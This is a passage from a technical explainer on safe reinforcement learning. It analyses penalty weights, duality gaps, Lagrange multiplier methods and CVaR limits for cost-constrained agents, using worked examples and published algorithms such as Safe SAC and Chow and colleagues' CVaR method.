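A designer can treat a cost limit as a problem of this kind by declaring failure when the accumulated cost exceeds c. The result then applies to a constant penalty for each violating episode, not to a penalty on the excess. In the last example, where the cost is evenly spread, a constant penalty above 2 points would make the robot take the detour whenever the shortcut's cost exceeds the threshold. A penalty on the excess can't do this at any finite weight, because the penalty for a tiny overrun is almost zero.

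The theorem covers only deterministic systems. Massiani, Heim and their co-authors expect their theorem to extend to systems with random disturbances if the agent starts in the invariance kernel, the set of states from which it can avoid failure under any disturbance. If this set is empty, they expect penalising failure to make the optimal policy worse, and they suggest limiting the amount of risk instead.

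### When no policy can avoid violations

If every policy sometimes exceeds the threshold, Jiang and colleagues' bound does not apply, but a similar one survives with a different policy for comparison. Let β_min be the least expected excess that any policy attains, and let Ψ_min be the highest reward among the policies that attain it. The penalised optimum π_λ does at least as well as the best of these policies, so

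R(π_λ) − λX(π_λ) ≥ Ψ_min − λβ_min.

Since R(π_λ) is at most Ψ*, rearranging gives

β^λ ≤ β_min + (Ψ* − Ψ_min)/λ.

If violations are avoidable, then β_min = 0 and Ψ_min = Ψ̄, so the original theorem applies. Otherwise, the trade-off curve starts at β_min instead of 0, and the excess approaches β_min as λ grows. In a finite problem, the excess reaches β_min at a finite weight, for the same reason as before.

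The six-state example needs this version when the agent must choose each route with probability at least 0.1. β_min is then 0.2, as found earlier, and the policy that attains it earns 4 points. The unconstrained optimum takes the safe route with probability 0.1, the minimum allowed, and earns 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5 points. The bound is therefore 0.2 + 3.5/λ, or 0.27 at λ = 50. The actual excess is 0.2 for every weight above 5.

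A designer can find β_min by setting all rewards to zero and training the agent only to minimise excess. *Safe Value Functions* contains a deterministic counterpart. When the reward is zero everywhere, any positive penalty is large enough, and the resulting values show which states are in the viability kernel.

The argument also works with any other policy π₀ in place of the one with the least excess:

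X(π_λ) ≤ X(π₀) + (Ψ* − R(π₀))/λ.

This is often more useful, because the designer only needs to know the excess and reward of one reasonably safe policy. It may also give a tighter bound at moderate weights if the policy with the least excess earns very little reward.

### Does the noisy grid have a zero-violation policy?

Jiang and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 64 cells, 18 of them pits. The threshold is 2 and each pit has a cost between 1 and 1.5, so, as they note, the robot can pass through at most one pit. The robot slips with probability 0.05 at each step, and an episode lasts up to 200 steps.

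Assume that random moves are independent and equally likely in all four directions, and that no walls block the way. The robot then moves in any given direction with probability at least 0.05/4 = 0.0125 at every step, whatever the policy. Of the 64 cells, 49 lie within nine moves of the robot's starting corner and only 46 are free of pits, so at least one of those 49 cells has a pit. Two more moves take the robot out of the pit and back in. Every policy therefore has a probability of at least 0.0125^11, or about 10^−21, of visiting pits twice and exceeding the threshold.

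So the grid has no zero-violation policy, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. Raising the threshold would hardly help. In 200 steps, an unlucky robot could enter pits more than 90 times, so every policy would still have some chance of a violation even with a threshold of 90 units.

A probability of 10^−21 is negligible in practice, but it is only a lower limit. The actual probability depends on how close the safe route comes to the pits. If the robot passes beside a pit at ten of its steps, it slips into pits at least twice in about 0.7% of episodes. With pit costs spread evenly between 1 and 1.5, the expected excess is roughly 0.0035. This is far below a budget of 0.1, so the noise makes little difference at moderate weights.

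In another test by Jiang and colleagues, a robot crosses a square with a puddle in the middle. They allowed 8 steps in the puddle, and report that they could not choose a very small threshold because, with the noise, the robot would hardly reach its goal.

Some noisy systems still have a zero-violation policy. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues, 2024) describes an energy store whose level must stay between 0 and 1. Random consumption changes the level by at most 0.05 per step, and the operator can change it by up to 0.25, which is always enough to correct the disturbance. On the grid, by contrast, a slip replaces the robot's own move, so the robot cannot correct its course during a run of slips.

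### What an infinite weight means

Jiang and colleagues also prove that when λ = ∞, the penalised problem reduces to maximising reward among policies that never exceed the threshold, assuming at least one such policy exists. Any policy that exceeds the threshold with positive probability has a penalised reward of minus infinity, so the agent chooses the best of the others.

If every policy sometimes violates the threshold, an infinite penalty weight gives them all a penalised reward of minus infinity. The objective then gives no reason to prefer a careful robot to a reckless one. Reinhardt and colleagues describe the same problem for infinite penalties in control. An optimal policy exists only on the largest set of states that the controller can keep the system in whatever transitions occur, and outside this set the optimal cost is infinite.

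Setting λ to infinity is therefore different from letting a finite weight grow.

| Problem | At λ = ∞ | As finite λ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Violations avoidable, V continuous at 0 | Best zero-violation policy | Excess tends to 0, reward to Ψ̄ |
| Violations avoidable, V jumps at 0 | Best zero-violation policy | Excess tends to 0, reward stays above Ψ̄ |
| Violations unavoidable | All policies equally bad | Excess tends to β_min |

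The conference paper by Jiang and colleagues gives an example of the last row. On the six-state example, they compare their method with an earlier one that assigns a reward of minus infinity to any route above the threshold. To run the earlier method, they had to drop the rule that every route has probability at least 0.1, because otherwise no policy would have a finite objective. Without the rule, the earlier method always takes the safe route and earns 3 points, compared with 4 for their own policy. They call the earlier method too conservative, but their own policy exceeds the threshold in 20% of episodes, which their limit on average cost allows and a limit on every episode would not.

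Ruling out all violations, rather than allowing a budget of β, lowers the optimal value by V(β) − V(0). In the six-state example without the minimum probabilities, this loss is half a point for β = 0.1 and the full 5 points for β = 1. On a simulated highway, Jiang and colleagues found that a weight of 1 worked well, while large weights gave results close to those of a zero-violation limit. Both this test and their grid test used the whole-cost penalty.

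When violations are unavoidable, the agent can lose much more reward, because at a large enough weight it gives up any amount of reward for a tiny reduction in excess. Suppose the start corner of the grid is far from all pits, so a robot that stays there for 200 steps has almost no excess but loses 200 points. The route past ten pits takes 30 steps and earns 70 points, with an expected excess of 0.0035. The difference in reward is 270 points, so once λ exceeds about 270/0.0035, or 77,000, the robot prefers to stay in the corner and never reaches its goal.

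A much smaller weight is enough for a realistic budget. If the comparison policy is the route past the pits and the reward is capped at 100 points, the expected excess is at most 0.0035 + 30/λ. A weight of about 310 therefore guarantees an excess of at most 0.1. At that weight, the penalty reduces the robot's reward by only about 1 point on its way to the goal.

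## Can every budget be reached by choosing a weight?

The theorem starts from a weight and gives the budget that the resulting policy respects, but a designer usually starts from the budget. Jiang and colleagues write in the conference paper that some weight always yields a policy within any predefined risk limit. This is correct for expected excess if a zero-violation policy exists, since a weight of (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/β is enough. A policy within the budget may still earn much less than the best one within it. They make a weaker claim about the best policy, that "there are confidence levels where the equivalence happens". If the budget is fixed in advance, training can miss the best policy even at the right weight.

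### Many budgets, one weight

Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the agent in the six-state example may choose each route with any probability. If it takes a risky route with probability q, it earns 3 + 5q points on average and has an expected excess of q. The best policy within the budget therefore has q = 0.5 and earns an average of 5.5 points.

The penalised reward is 3 + (5 − λ)q. As before, the agent always takes a risky route when λ is below 5 and the safe route when λ is above 5, so its excess is either 1 or 0. The value q = 0.5 is optimal only at λ = 5, where every other q is also optimal because they all give a penalised reward of 3.

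All budgets strictly between 0 and 1 share this weight because they lie on one straight segment of the trade-off curve, with slope 5. Where the curve bends smoothly, each budget has its own weight. In the earlier example with a reward of 3 + √a and an excess of a, the weight for a budget β is 1/(2√β), or about 1.58 for β = 0.1. The formula (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/β gives 10. At that weight the agent's excess is only 0.0025, and it earns 3.05 points instead of the 3.32 it would earn by using the full budget.

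### Zero duality gap and the missing policy

The tie at λ = 5 may seem to contradict a well-known result. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that a constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same optimal value. For a budget β, let

g(λ) = max over π of {R(π) − λ(X(π) − β)}.

The second term never lowers the value of a policy within the budget, so g(λ) is at least V(β) for every weight. The duality gap is the difference between the smallest g(λ) and V(β). Paternain and colleagues show that it is zero if rewards are bounded, some policy stays strictly within the limits, and the optimal reward is a concave function of the limits. They derive the concavity from the fact that occupancy measures form a convex set. Their proof covers discounted totals in an endless task, but the earlier argument for the trade-off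 curve gives the same concavity for finite episodes.

In the six-state example with β = 0.5, g(λ) is the larger of 8 − 0.5λ and 3 + 0.5λ. Its minimum is 5.5, at λ = 5, which equals V(0.5), so the gap is zero. But different policies reach this value in different ways:

| Policy | Reward | Term for the budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always risky | 8 | −5 × 0.5 = −2.5 | 5.5 |
| Half and half | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
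| Always safe | 3 | +5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 5.5 |

The risky policy breaks the budget, and the penalty term raises the safe policy's score for leaving some of the budget unused. A zero duality gap guarantees that the best policy within the budget is among the maximisers at the right weight, but an algorithm that accepts any maximiser may return a different one.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two limits. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing each available action with probability 1/2 is optimal, and the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

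To replace the limits with weights, let a step at the base earn 1 point, a step in the first region λ₁ points, and a step in the second λ₂ points. If the weights differ, the agent neglects the region with the lower weight. If they are equal and below 1, it returns to the base at every opportunity and spends only half its time in the regions, although the limits require two thirds. If they are equal and above 1, it stays in a region and never returns to the base. The optimal policy maximizes points only when λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, but then so does every other policy, because each earns 1 point per step. The duality gap is zero here too.

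### When the class of policies is limited

Zero duality gap depends on the agent's ability to randomise. Suppose the agent has to pick one route for good, and the six-state example has a further route that earns 5 points and costs 4.5 units. Its excess is 0.5, so it is the best single route for a budget of 0.5. But 5 − 0.5λ exceeds 8 − λ only when λ is above 6, and exceeds 3 only when λ is below 4, so no weight makes the agent choose it. The smallest g(λ) is still 5.5, so the duality gap is 0.5. If the route earned 6 points, it would lie above the line between the other two, and the agent would choose it at every weight between 4 and 6.

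Paternain and colleagues show that the loss can be small for policies represented by neural networks. They call a class of policies ε-universal if, for every possible policy, the class contains one whose action probabilities in each state differ from that policy's by at most ε, summed over actions. The occupancy measures of the two policies, scaled to sum to 1, then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the difference is at most 0.1, which can change the expected reward by up to 10% of its largest possible value. Policies that always take the same action in a state are far from universal, because always taking one of two routes differs by 1 from taking each with probability one half.

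A network that observes only the robot's current cell, however large, also generally cannot represent a mixture of two such policies, because the agent would have to remember which one it is following and the current cell does not contain this information. If the agent tosses a coin before each episode to choose a policy and remembers the result, the trade-off curve is concave again.

### Searching for the weight

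Since the excess never rises as the weight increases, a designer can search for a weight by bisection, starting with the range from 0 to a weight that guarantees the budget is met. The designer trains a policy at the midpoint, measures its excess, and keeps the upper half of the range if the excess is above β and the lower half otherwise. In the six-state example with β = 0.5, a designer who overestimates the reward gap as 6 starts with the range from 0 to 12.

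| Training run | Weight | Excess | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 to 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 to 6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 to 6 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 0 | 4.5 to 5.25 |
| 5 | 4.875 | 1 | 4.875 to 5.25 |

Further runs narrow the range around 5, but the excess remains 1 at the lower end and 0 at the upper end. The designer can combine the two policies by having the agent pick one at random before each episode. The agent picks the lower end's policy with probability (β − X₂)/(X₁ − X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are the excesses of the policies at the lower and upper ends. Here this probability is 0.5, and the mixture earns 5.5 points with an excess of 0.5.

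A designer who doesn't want the agent to gamble can keep the policy from the upper end. The line touching the trade-off curve at that policy limits the loss in reward, so V(β) exceeds the reward of π_λ by at most λ(β − X(π_λ)). At λ = 5.25 the bound is 2.625 points, and the actual loss is 2.5. The designer can compute the bound without knowing the curve, provided the policy is optimal for its weight.

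Bisection needs a complete training run for every weight it tries. It also needs an accurate measurement of the excess after each run, since one wrong comparison with β discards the half of the range that contains the right weight.

### Adjusting a multiplier during training

A multiplier method searches within a single training run. After each policy update it changes the weight by the measured violation of the budget:

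λ ← (λ + η(X − β))^+,

where η is a step size. With η = 1, a starting value of 4.2 and a policy that is always optimal for the current weight, the six-state example develops as follows:

| Update | λ | Route | Excess X | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | Risky | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 4.7 | Risky | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 5.2 | Safe | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 4.7 | Risky | 1 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 5.2 | Safe | 0 | −0.5 |

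From the second update on, the method keeps alternating between the routes. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 5 but doesn't stop the switching. Over a cycle, the excess averages 0.5 and the reward averages 5.5, both exactly right. For a budget of 0.1, λ would rise by 0.9 after a risky route and fall by 0.1 after a safe one, so the agent would take a risky route once in ten episodes. Whenever training stops, though, the final policy is either always risky or always safe.

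Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for long-run averages. If the multipliers keep changing and the agent always follows an optimal policy for their current values, its behaviour over time satisfies the limits with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds the gap between the amount collected in one step and the required average. They stress that no single policy the agent follows needs to be close to optimal.

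Their remedy is to keep updating the multiplier after training. They add the multiplier to the state and train one policy for a range of values. In use, the agent measures its cost, adjusts the multiplier at regular intervals and acts according to the current value. For a limit on excess, the state would contain both the multiplier and the accumulated cost. In the six-state example, an agent that adjusts the multiplier after every episode would take a risky route in exactly 50 of 100 episodes, while an agent that chose by coin toss would typically miss 50 by about 5. The method suits a robot that runs the same task many times and can measure its cost, but it gives little assurance about a single run.

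Another approach is to make the optimal policy unique. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) first shows that a standard multiplier method oscillates on a problem with a single choice between two actions. The usual guarantees for such methods apply to a mixture of all the policies from training. To use this mixture, a designer has to store every policy and draw one at random, and that policy may violate the limit badly.

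Lu and colleagues instead add a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. With a bonus weight ω, the probability of a risky route in the six-state example becomes

q = 2 / (2 + exp((λ − 5)/ω)).

The excess falls smoothly from almost 1 to 0 as λ grows, so each budget in between has its own weight and a single corresponding policy. For ω = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the weight is about 5.07. The weight has to be set accurately, because at 5.17 the excess is already down to 0.27. A larger ω makes the excess less sensitive to the weight, but it also generally reduces the reward more, because it gives the agent a bonus for randomising where it should not.

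Their method also pulls the multiplier slightly towards zero at each update, which damps its movement. They prove that the final policy comes within about ε of the optimal reward and violates each limit by at most about ε. If the algorithm solves the penalised problem almost exactly before each multiplier update, it needs about 1/ε² policy updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. With only one policy update per multiplier update and a good starting policy, it needs about 1/ε^3.5. Halving the error takes about 4 times as many updates in the first case and 11 times as many in the second. They give a rate of 1/ε^10 for the earlier method of Müller and colleagues, so halving the error there takes about 1,000 times as many updates.

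These rates omit constants and assume that some policy meets the limits with a margin. When the limit is on excess, that margin is at most β, so small budgets are harder to handle. The guarantee also allows a small violation, so a designer who must not exceed β should train with a slightly smaller budget.

### A penalty on the overrun of the budget

A penalty can also leave the agent free to use its whole budget and apply only beyond it. The objective is then

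R(π) − ρ(X(π) − β)^+,

with a fixed weight ρ. In the six-state example with β = 0.5, this is 3 + 5q for q up to 0.5. Beyond that, each further unit of q adds 5 points of reward and ρ points of penalty. For every ρ above 5, the unique optimum is q = 0.5. A weight of 60 gives the same policy as a weight of 6, whereas an ordinary excess penalty would rule out the risky routes at both.

This holds in general. Let λ be the slope of a line that touches the trade-off curve at β. A policy with excess X above β earns at most V(β) + λ(X − β), so its penalised reward is at most

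V(β) − (ρ − λ)(X − β).

For ρ > λ this is less than V(β), so the best policy for the budget is also optimal for the penalised objective. The penalty is therefore exact at a finite weight, and any ρ above (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/β suffices. The penalty also works where randomising is impossible. The route with 5 points and an excess of 0.5, which no ordinary weight selects, becomes the best single route once ρ exceeds 6. At β = 0 the objective reduces to the ordinary excess penalty, and a finite exact weight may not exist.

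The drawback is that (X − β)^+, like the excess of the average cost, depends on all episodes together and can't be turned into a reward for single episodes, so a standard algorithm can't optimise it directly. The designer has to estimate X for the current policy, then apply the full weight ρ if the estimate is above β and no weight if it is below.

When ρ is large, this switching causes large swings in q. If a gradient method adjusts q with a step size of 0.01, each step below 0.5 raises q by 0.05. With ρ = 50, a step from just above 0.5 lowers q by 0.45, to about 0.05, and the next nine steps bring it back. With ρ = 6, the downward step is 0.01.

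In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon describe P3O, an existing method of this type for limits on average cost, which relies on large coefficients and so risks the noisy gradients mentioned earlier. They object to penalty methods in general because the designer has to tune the factor carefully, and violations persist if it is too low. They also criticise multipliers for lagging behind the policy. In the six-state example with η = 0.1, a multiplier that starts at 2 rises by 0.05 per update, so it takes 60 updates to reach 5, and the agent takes a risky route throughout.

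Constraint-sensitive policy optimisation keeps the multiplier and adds a quadratic penalty on the overrun. Applied to excess, the quadratic term is (κ/2)((X − β)^+)². With λ still at 2 and κ = 10, the agent maximises 3q − 5((q − 0.5)^+)² and chooses q = 0.8. With the multiplier alone, it would choose q = 1. As λ approaches 5, the overrun shrinks to zero. The quadratic term alone would leave an overrun of 5/κ no matter how long training lasts.

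The researchers choose a new κ before each round of policy updates. To avoid overshooting, they make κ small when a small change in the network's parameters has a large effect on cost, and they make it large when the effect is small. The correction is zero for policies within the limit, and they prove that it does not change the first-order optimality conditions of the constrained problem.

The experiments covered nine simulated robot tasks, with a limit of 25 on average cost and five training runs per task. The method earned the highest reward within the limit in all four navigation tasks. In one of them, it scored 23.8 points compared with 21.8 for a plain multiplier method, although the confidence intervals overlap. On a running task, a rival method scored 2,871 points within the limit, while this method scored 2,008. The method still needs some tuning, since the experiments used different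 correction strengths for navigation and locomotion.

The results are weak evidence against a fixed penalty on excess cost. None of the three penalty methods in the comparison subtracts a fixed multiple of each episode's excess cost, and all the tests concerned average cost.

### Why a large weight slows learning

The stronger reason to avoid large weights is statistical. Suppose a policy exceeds the threshold by 1 unit in one episode out of 1,000, and λ = 50. Its penalty is 50 points in that episode and 0 in the others. The mean penalty is 0.05 points, but the standard deviation is

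50 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 1.6.

About 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain no violation, so the policy usually appears free of risk. A batch with one violation gives a mean penalty of 0.5, ten times the true value. The designer needs about 100,000 episodes to measure the mean penalty with a standard error of 10%.

That number is the same for every weight, because λ multiplies the mean and the standard deviation equally. But a larger weight increases the noise relative to the reward. The average penalty over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.016 points at λ = 5 and 0.16 points at λ = 50. If two policies differ by 0.1 points of reward, 100 episodes are enough to distinguish them at λ = 5 but not at λ = 50.

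In the six-state example with a budget of 0.1, the formula gives a weight of 50, while a multiplier would settle near 5. Multiplier methods therefore often work with less noise. They still have the underlying problem, though, because updating λ requires an estimate of the same rare excess.

### Safe DQN and Safe SAC

Jiang and colleagues tested their penalties with two algorithms, neither of which takes a budget as an input. Safe DQN builds on the deep Q-network, which predicts each action's total future reward and picks the action with the highest prediction. The network also receives the accumulated cost as an input, and only the penalty discourages violations. Since the trained agent always picks the same action in a given state, it can't learn a policy that chooses each of two actions half the time.

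Safe SAC builds on soft actor-critic, which trains a separate, randomising policy with an entropy bonus. Safe SAC has two further safeguards. It uses the filter mentioned earlier to exclude actions whose predicted total cost is too high, and if the current policy is unsafe, the update lowers the predicted cost instead of raising the reward.

Both algorithms can reduce λ by 5% at a time but never raise it. In the runs whose settings Jiang and colleagues report, Safe SAC starts at λ = 2 and has a floor of 0.1, which λ can come close to after 58 reductions. The rule doesn't include β, so it cannot steer the excess towards a budget.

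The rule can even lead from a safe policy to an unsafe one. This happens in the six-state example with the whole-cost penalty if we leave out random exploration and Safe SAC's safeguards. The agent prefers the safe route when λ is above 1, so it is safe at λ = 2 and the rule starts to lower the weight. After 14 reductions λ is 0.975, and the agent switches to a risky route with a cost of 5. The highest cost is now above the threshold of 4, so the rule leaves λ at 0.975 and the agent remains unsafe, whereas a multiplier would rise again.

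On the grid with a limit on average cost, Safe SAC and Safe DQN both met the limit after about 1,000 episodes and earned similar rewards, while two earlier methods for average limits exceeded it. On two robot navigation tasks with an average-cost limit of 15, Safe SAC earned the most reward of the methods that complied. Safe DQN was less reliable, and in the puddle task it stayed within the limit but never reached the goal. All results are averages over five runs.

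Jiang and colleagues tested what the penalty contributes by comparing Safe SAC with plain soft actor-critic and with a version that has the accumulated cost and the action filter but no penalty. On the grid, only the full algorithm combined good reward with compliance. On the highway, the version without a penalty was safe but too cautious, and adding the penalty corrected this. So the penalty helps an agent that already has the filter. The researchers did not test Safe SAC with the penalty but without the filter, which would have come closest to the theorem's setting.

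In their test of five fixed weights, described earlier, they report expected reward and expected cost for each weight but not the excess, so the results do not show which budget any of the weights enforced.

For CVaR, the researchers compared Safe SAC with WCSAC, which is designed to limit CVaR directly. Safe SAC had slightly higher expected reward and slightly lower expected cost on the task of merging into traffic. The two performed similarly on a robot navigation task. On the highway and puddle tasks, costs were mostly similar and Safe SAC earned more reward, which they attribute to its entropy bonus and paired reward predictors.

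These results provide little evidence about tail risk. Safe SAC used the same whole-cost penalty as before, and the researchers compared the algorithms by expected cost without reporting CVaR for either. They ran WCSAC at a risk level of 0.9, which they call "almost risk-neutral", because it performed best at that level. That description fits a tail share of 0.9 (CVaR_0.1 in the notation used here), because the average over the worst 90% of episodes is close to the mean.

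## How is a true CVaR limit enforced when the threshold must be learned?

In a limit CVaR_α(D) ≤ κ, the threshold above which excess cost counts is the policy's own value-at-risk, so it changes with the policy. Algorithms for CVaR limits therefore learn a trial threshold ν together with the policy and a multiplier. For any fixed ν, they solve the same excess-penalty problem as before. Learning ν makes the problem harder, because an agent that picks at random between two policies may break a CVaR limit that each of them meets.

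### Three updates at three speeds

CVaR is the minimum over ν of ν + E[(D − ν)^+]/(1 − α). Chow and colleagues build their Lagrangian from this expression. With a reward to maximise and a multiplier μ ≥ 0, it is

L(π, ν, μ) = R(π) − μ(ν + E[(D − ν)^+]/(1 − α) − κ).

The algorithm raises L by changing π and ν, and lowers it by changing μ. In each round it runs a batch of episodes with the current policy and makes three updates with step sizes η_ν, η_π and η_μ:

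- **Threshold:** ν ← ν − η_ν μ(1 − p/(1 − α)), where p is the share of the episodes with D ≥ ν.
- **Policy:** Each episode gets a score, its total reward minus μ(D − ν)^+/(1 − α). A gradient step of size η_π makes the actions of high-scoring episodes more likely.
- **Multiplier:** μ ← μ + η_μ(ν + m/(1 − α) − κ), where m is the average excess over ν in the batch.

Suppose α = 0.95, the threshold ν is 4, the multiplier μ is 2, the step size η_ν is 0.1, and the batch has 100 episodes. If eight episodes cost at least 4, then p/(1 − α) = 1.6 and ν rises by 0.12. If only three do, ν falls by 0.08. ν settles where about 5% of episodes exceed it, which is the value-at-risk. If the excess over 4 averages 0.2 across all episodes, counting those below 4 as zero, the estimated CVaR is 4 + 0.2/0.05 = 8. If the limit κ is 6, the policy exceeds it by 2, so μ rises by 2η_μ.

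All three step sizes shrink over time, but at different rates, so that the threshold ν moves fastest and the multiplier μ slowest. After k rounds, the steps could be k^−0.6 for ν, k^−0.8 for the policy and 1/k for μ, which satisfies Chow and colleagues' conditions. With these rates, the step for ν after 10,000 rounds is about 40 times the step for μ. The threshold can settle near the current policy's value-at-risk before the policy changes much, and the policy can settle before the multiplier does.

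Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges with probability one to a locally optimal solution of the CVaR-limited problem, meaning that no small change to its parameters earns more within the limit. They assume that episodes have a bounded length, that action probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and that some policy keeps CVaR strictly within the limit. The theorem covers only what happens as the number of rounds goes to infinity, so it gives no rate of convergence and no bound on violations during training.

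In this basic version, the policy depends only on the environment's current state. Chow and colleagues also give versions that add the remaining allowance to the state and update the policy after every step, which reduces the noise from long episodes. Since the allowance starts at ν, one of these versions can estimate the slope in ν by comparing the predicted values for slightly larger and slightly smaller starting allowances.

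### An excess penalty with a moving threshold

Rearranging the Lagrangian gives

L(π, ν, μ) = R(π) − (μ/(1 − α)) E[(D − ν)^+] + μ(κ − ν).

For fixed ν and μ, the last term is the same for every policy, so the best policy maximises reward minus an excess penalty with threshold ν and weight λ = μ/(1 − α). With μ = 2, the penalty is 40 points per unit of excess at α = 0.95 and 200 at α = 0.99.

The earlier bound on CVaR then applies with ν as the threshold. Let Ψ̄_ν be the highest reward of any policy that never costs more than ν, assuming there is one. Since λ(1 − α) = μ, the bound becomes

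CVaR_α(D) ≤ ν + (Ψ* − Ψ̄_ν)/μ.

In the six-state example, where the reward gap is 5 points, setting ν = 4 and μ = 10 guarantees a CVaR of at most 4.5 at every confidence level. A designer who only needs this guarantee does not have to learn the threshold ν. But learning it can increase reward, because a fixed threshold can exclude good policies that meet the CVaR limit.

### Mixing two acceptable policies

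Suppose an agent tosses a coin before each episode to choose between two policies. For a fixed ν, the expression ν + E[(D − ν)^+]/(1 − α) is linear in the occupancy measure of the augmented process, so its value for the mixture is the average of its values for the two policies. CVaR is the minimum of this expression over ν. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so the CVaR of the mixture is at least the average of the two CVaRs and can be higher.

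Let α = 0.5, so that CVaR is the mean of the worst half of episodes. One policy always costs 0.5. The other costs 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise.

| | Always 0.5 | 1 with probability 0.25 | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at ν = 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value at ν = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| CVaR_0.5 (the minimum) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

Each policy reaches its minimum at a different threshold, but the mixture must use a single threshold. The worst half of the mixture's episodes consists of all those that cost 1, with probability 0.125, and some that cost 0.5, with probability 0.375. The second policy's zero-cost episodes no longer offset its episodes that cost 1, because the first policy's episodes replace them in the worst half. With κ = 0.5, the mixture therefore violates the limit even though each policy satisfies it.

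Investors don't face this problem when they split their money between two assets. An investor who puts half in each takes half of each asset's loss in every scenario, and CVaR is convex under that kind of combination. But an agent that chooses between two policies by coin toss incurs the full cost of the one it picks.

### A duality gap in the six-state example

Strong duality holds for average limits because the best reward is a concave function of the limit. The argument uses mixtures, so it doesn't carry over to CVaR, and the six-state example shows that the conclusion can fail too. The example sets α = 0.5 and κ = 4. Its risky routes earn 8 points at a cost of 5, and its safe route earns 3 points at a cost of 3.

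If the agent takes a risky route with probability q, it earns 3 + 5q points on average. For q up to 0.5, the worst half of episodes includes all the risky ones and has a mean cost of 3 + 4q. For larger q, the mean cost is 5. The limit therefore allows q up to 0.25, which gives the highest average reward within the limit, 4.25 points. The table compares this policy with others at μ = 2.5.

| Probability of a risky route | Reward R | CVaR_0.5 | R − 2.5(CVaR_0.5 − 4) |
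|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 0.25 | 4.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 5.5 |

The highest penalised reward is 5.5, and the best policy within the limit falls 1.25 points short of it. No other multiplier closes this gap, because a smaller μ raises the value of the always-risky policy, 8 − μ, and a larger μ raises the value of the always-safe policy, 3 + μ. The duality gap is therefore 1.25 points, although the safe route meets the limit with one unit to spare. The best policy within the limit is never among the maximisers here, whereas with a limit on expected excess it was at least tied for first place at the right weight.

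Chow and colleagues' theorem concerns local solutions, and the right policy is still a local solution. At ν = 3 and μ = 1.25, a risky route loses 1.25 × 2/0.5 = 5 points, so it is worth exactly as much as the safe route. No small change to q or ν raises the Lagrangian above 4.25. But always taking a risky route and moving ν to 5 would raise the Lagrangian to 6.75, so an algorithm that solved each penalised problem globally would move away from the right policy.

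A local method can also get stuck at a bad policy. If the agent always takes a risky route, the value-at-risk is 5. At ν = 5 no route's cost exceeds the threshold, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to change, however large μ becomes. Taking the safe route slightly more often doesn't lower the CVaR either, because the worst half of episodes still all have a cost of 5. Noise in ν may help the agent escape this policy by pushing the threshold below 5 for a while.

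### Duality for limits on single steps

In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) prove an exact duality result for a different kind of risk limit. They apply optimized certainty equivalents to the reward or cost of single steps, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action, rather than to an episode's total. Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that includes CVaR and, like it, have an auxiliary threshold to optimise over.

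A limit on the CVaR of trajectory cost can distinguish the robot policy that spends two steps on hazardous cells in every episode from the one that spends forty steps there in one episode out of twenty. A per-step limit cannot, because both policies have the same distribution of single-step costs if episodes have equal length and all steps count equally.

Lee and colleagues first fix the thresholds, which leaves an ordinary problem with limits on averages. Strong duality then holds if rewards are bounded and some policy meets the limits strictly. They assume that such a policy exists for every threshold in a region around the best one. Within that region, maximising over the thresholds last gives exactly the value of the original problem. For the ε-universal neural networks described earlier, the loss is at most of order ε/(1 − γ).

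They leave open whether full strong duality holds without conditions. In the six-state example, the multiplier cannot be fixed first and the policy and threshold chosen together afterwards. Suppose instead that a task has a single state, and at every step the agent chooses between 8 points at a cost of 5 and 3 points at a cost of 3. The per-step CVaR depends on q as before. Maximising over the threshold last gives 4.25, while fixing the multiplier first gives 5.5.

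Lee and colleagues criticise Chow and colleagues for showing no meaningful relation between the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version. The criticism is fair for global solutions, as the gap of 1.25 shows, but Chow and colleagues do establish a local relation. Lee and colleagues' own algorithm also has only a local guarantee in practice. Before each update of the threshold and multiplier, it runs a standard learning algorithm to find an approximately optimal policy. When ε is small, it needs on the order of 1/ε^8 updates to come within ε of a stationary point, so halving ε requires about 256 times as many updates.

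In four simulated navigation tasks, agents trained with limits had zero cost in the last ten evaluation episodes, compared with 38 to 207 for an agent trained without them. The reward fell in three of the tasks, including a drop from 24.3 to 2.6 in one. Ten episodes without cost are weak evidence about how often rare failures occur.

### Estimating the tail from episodes

Chow and colleagues' three updates all need an estimate of the tail, but a batch of episodes contains little information about it. With 100 episodes and α = 0.95, only five are used to estimate the tail mean. If costs within the tail have a standard deviation of 10, the estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 even when ν is exactly right.

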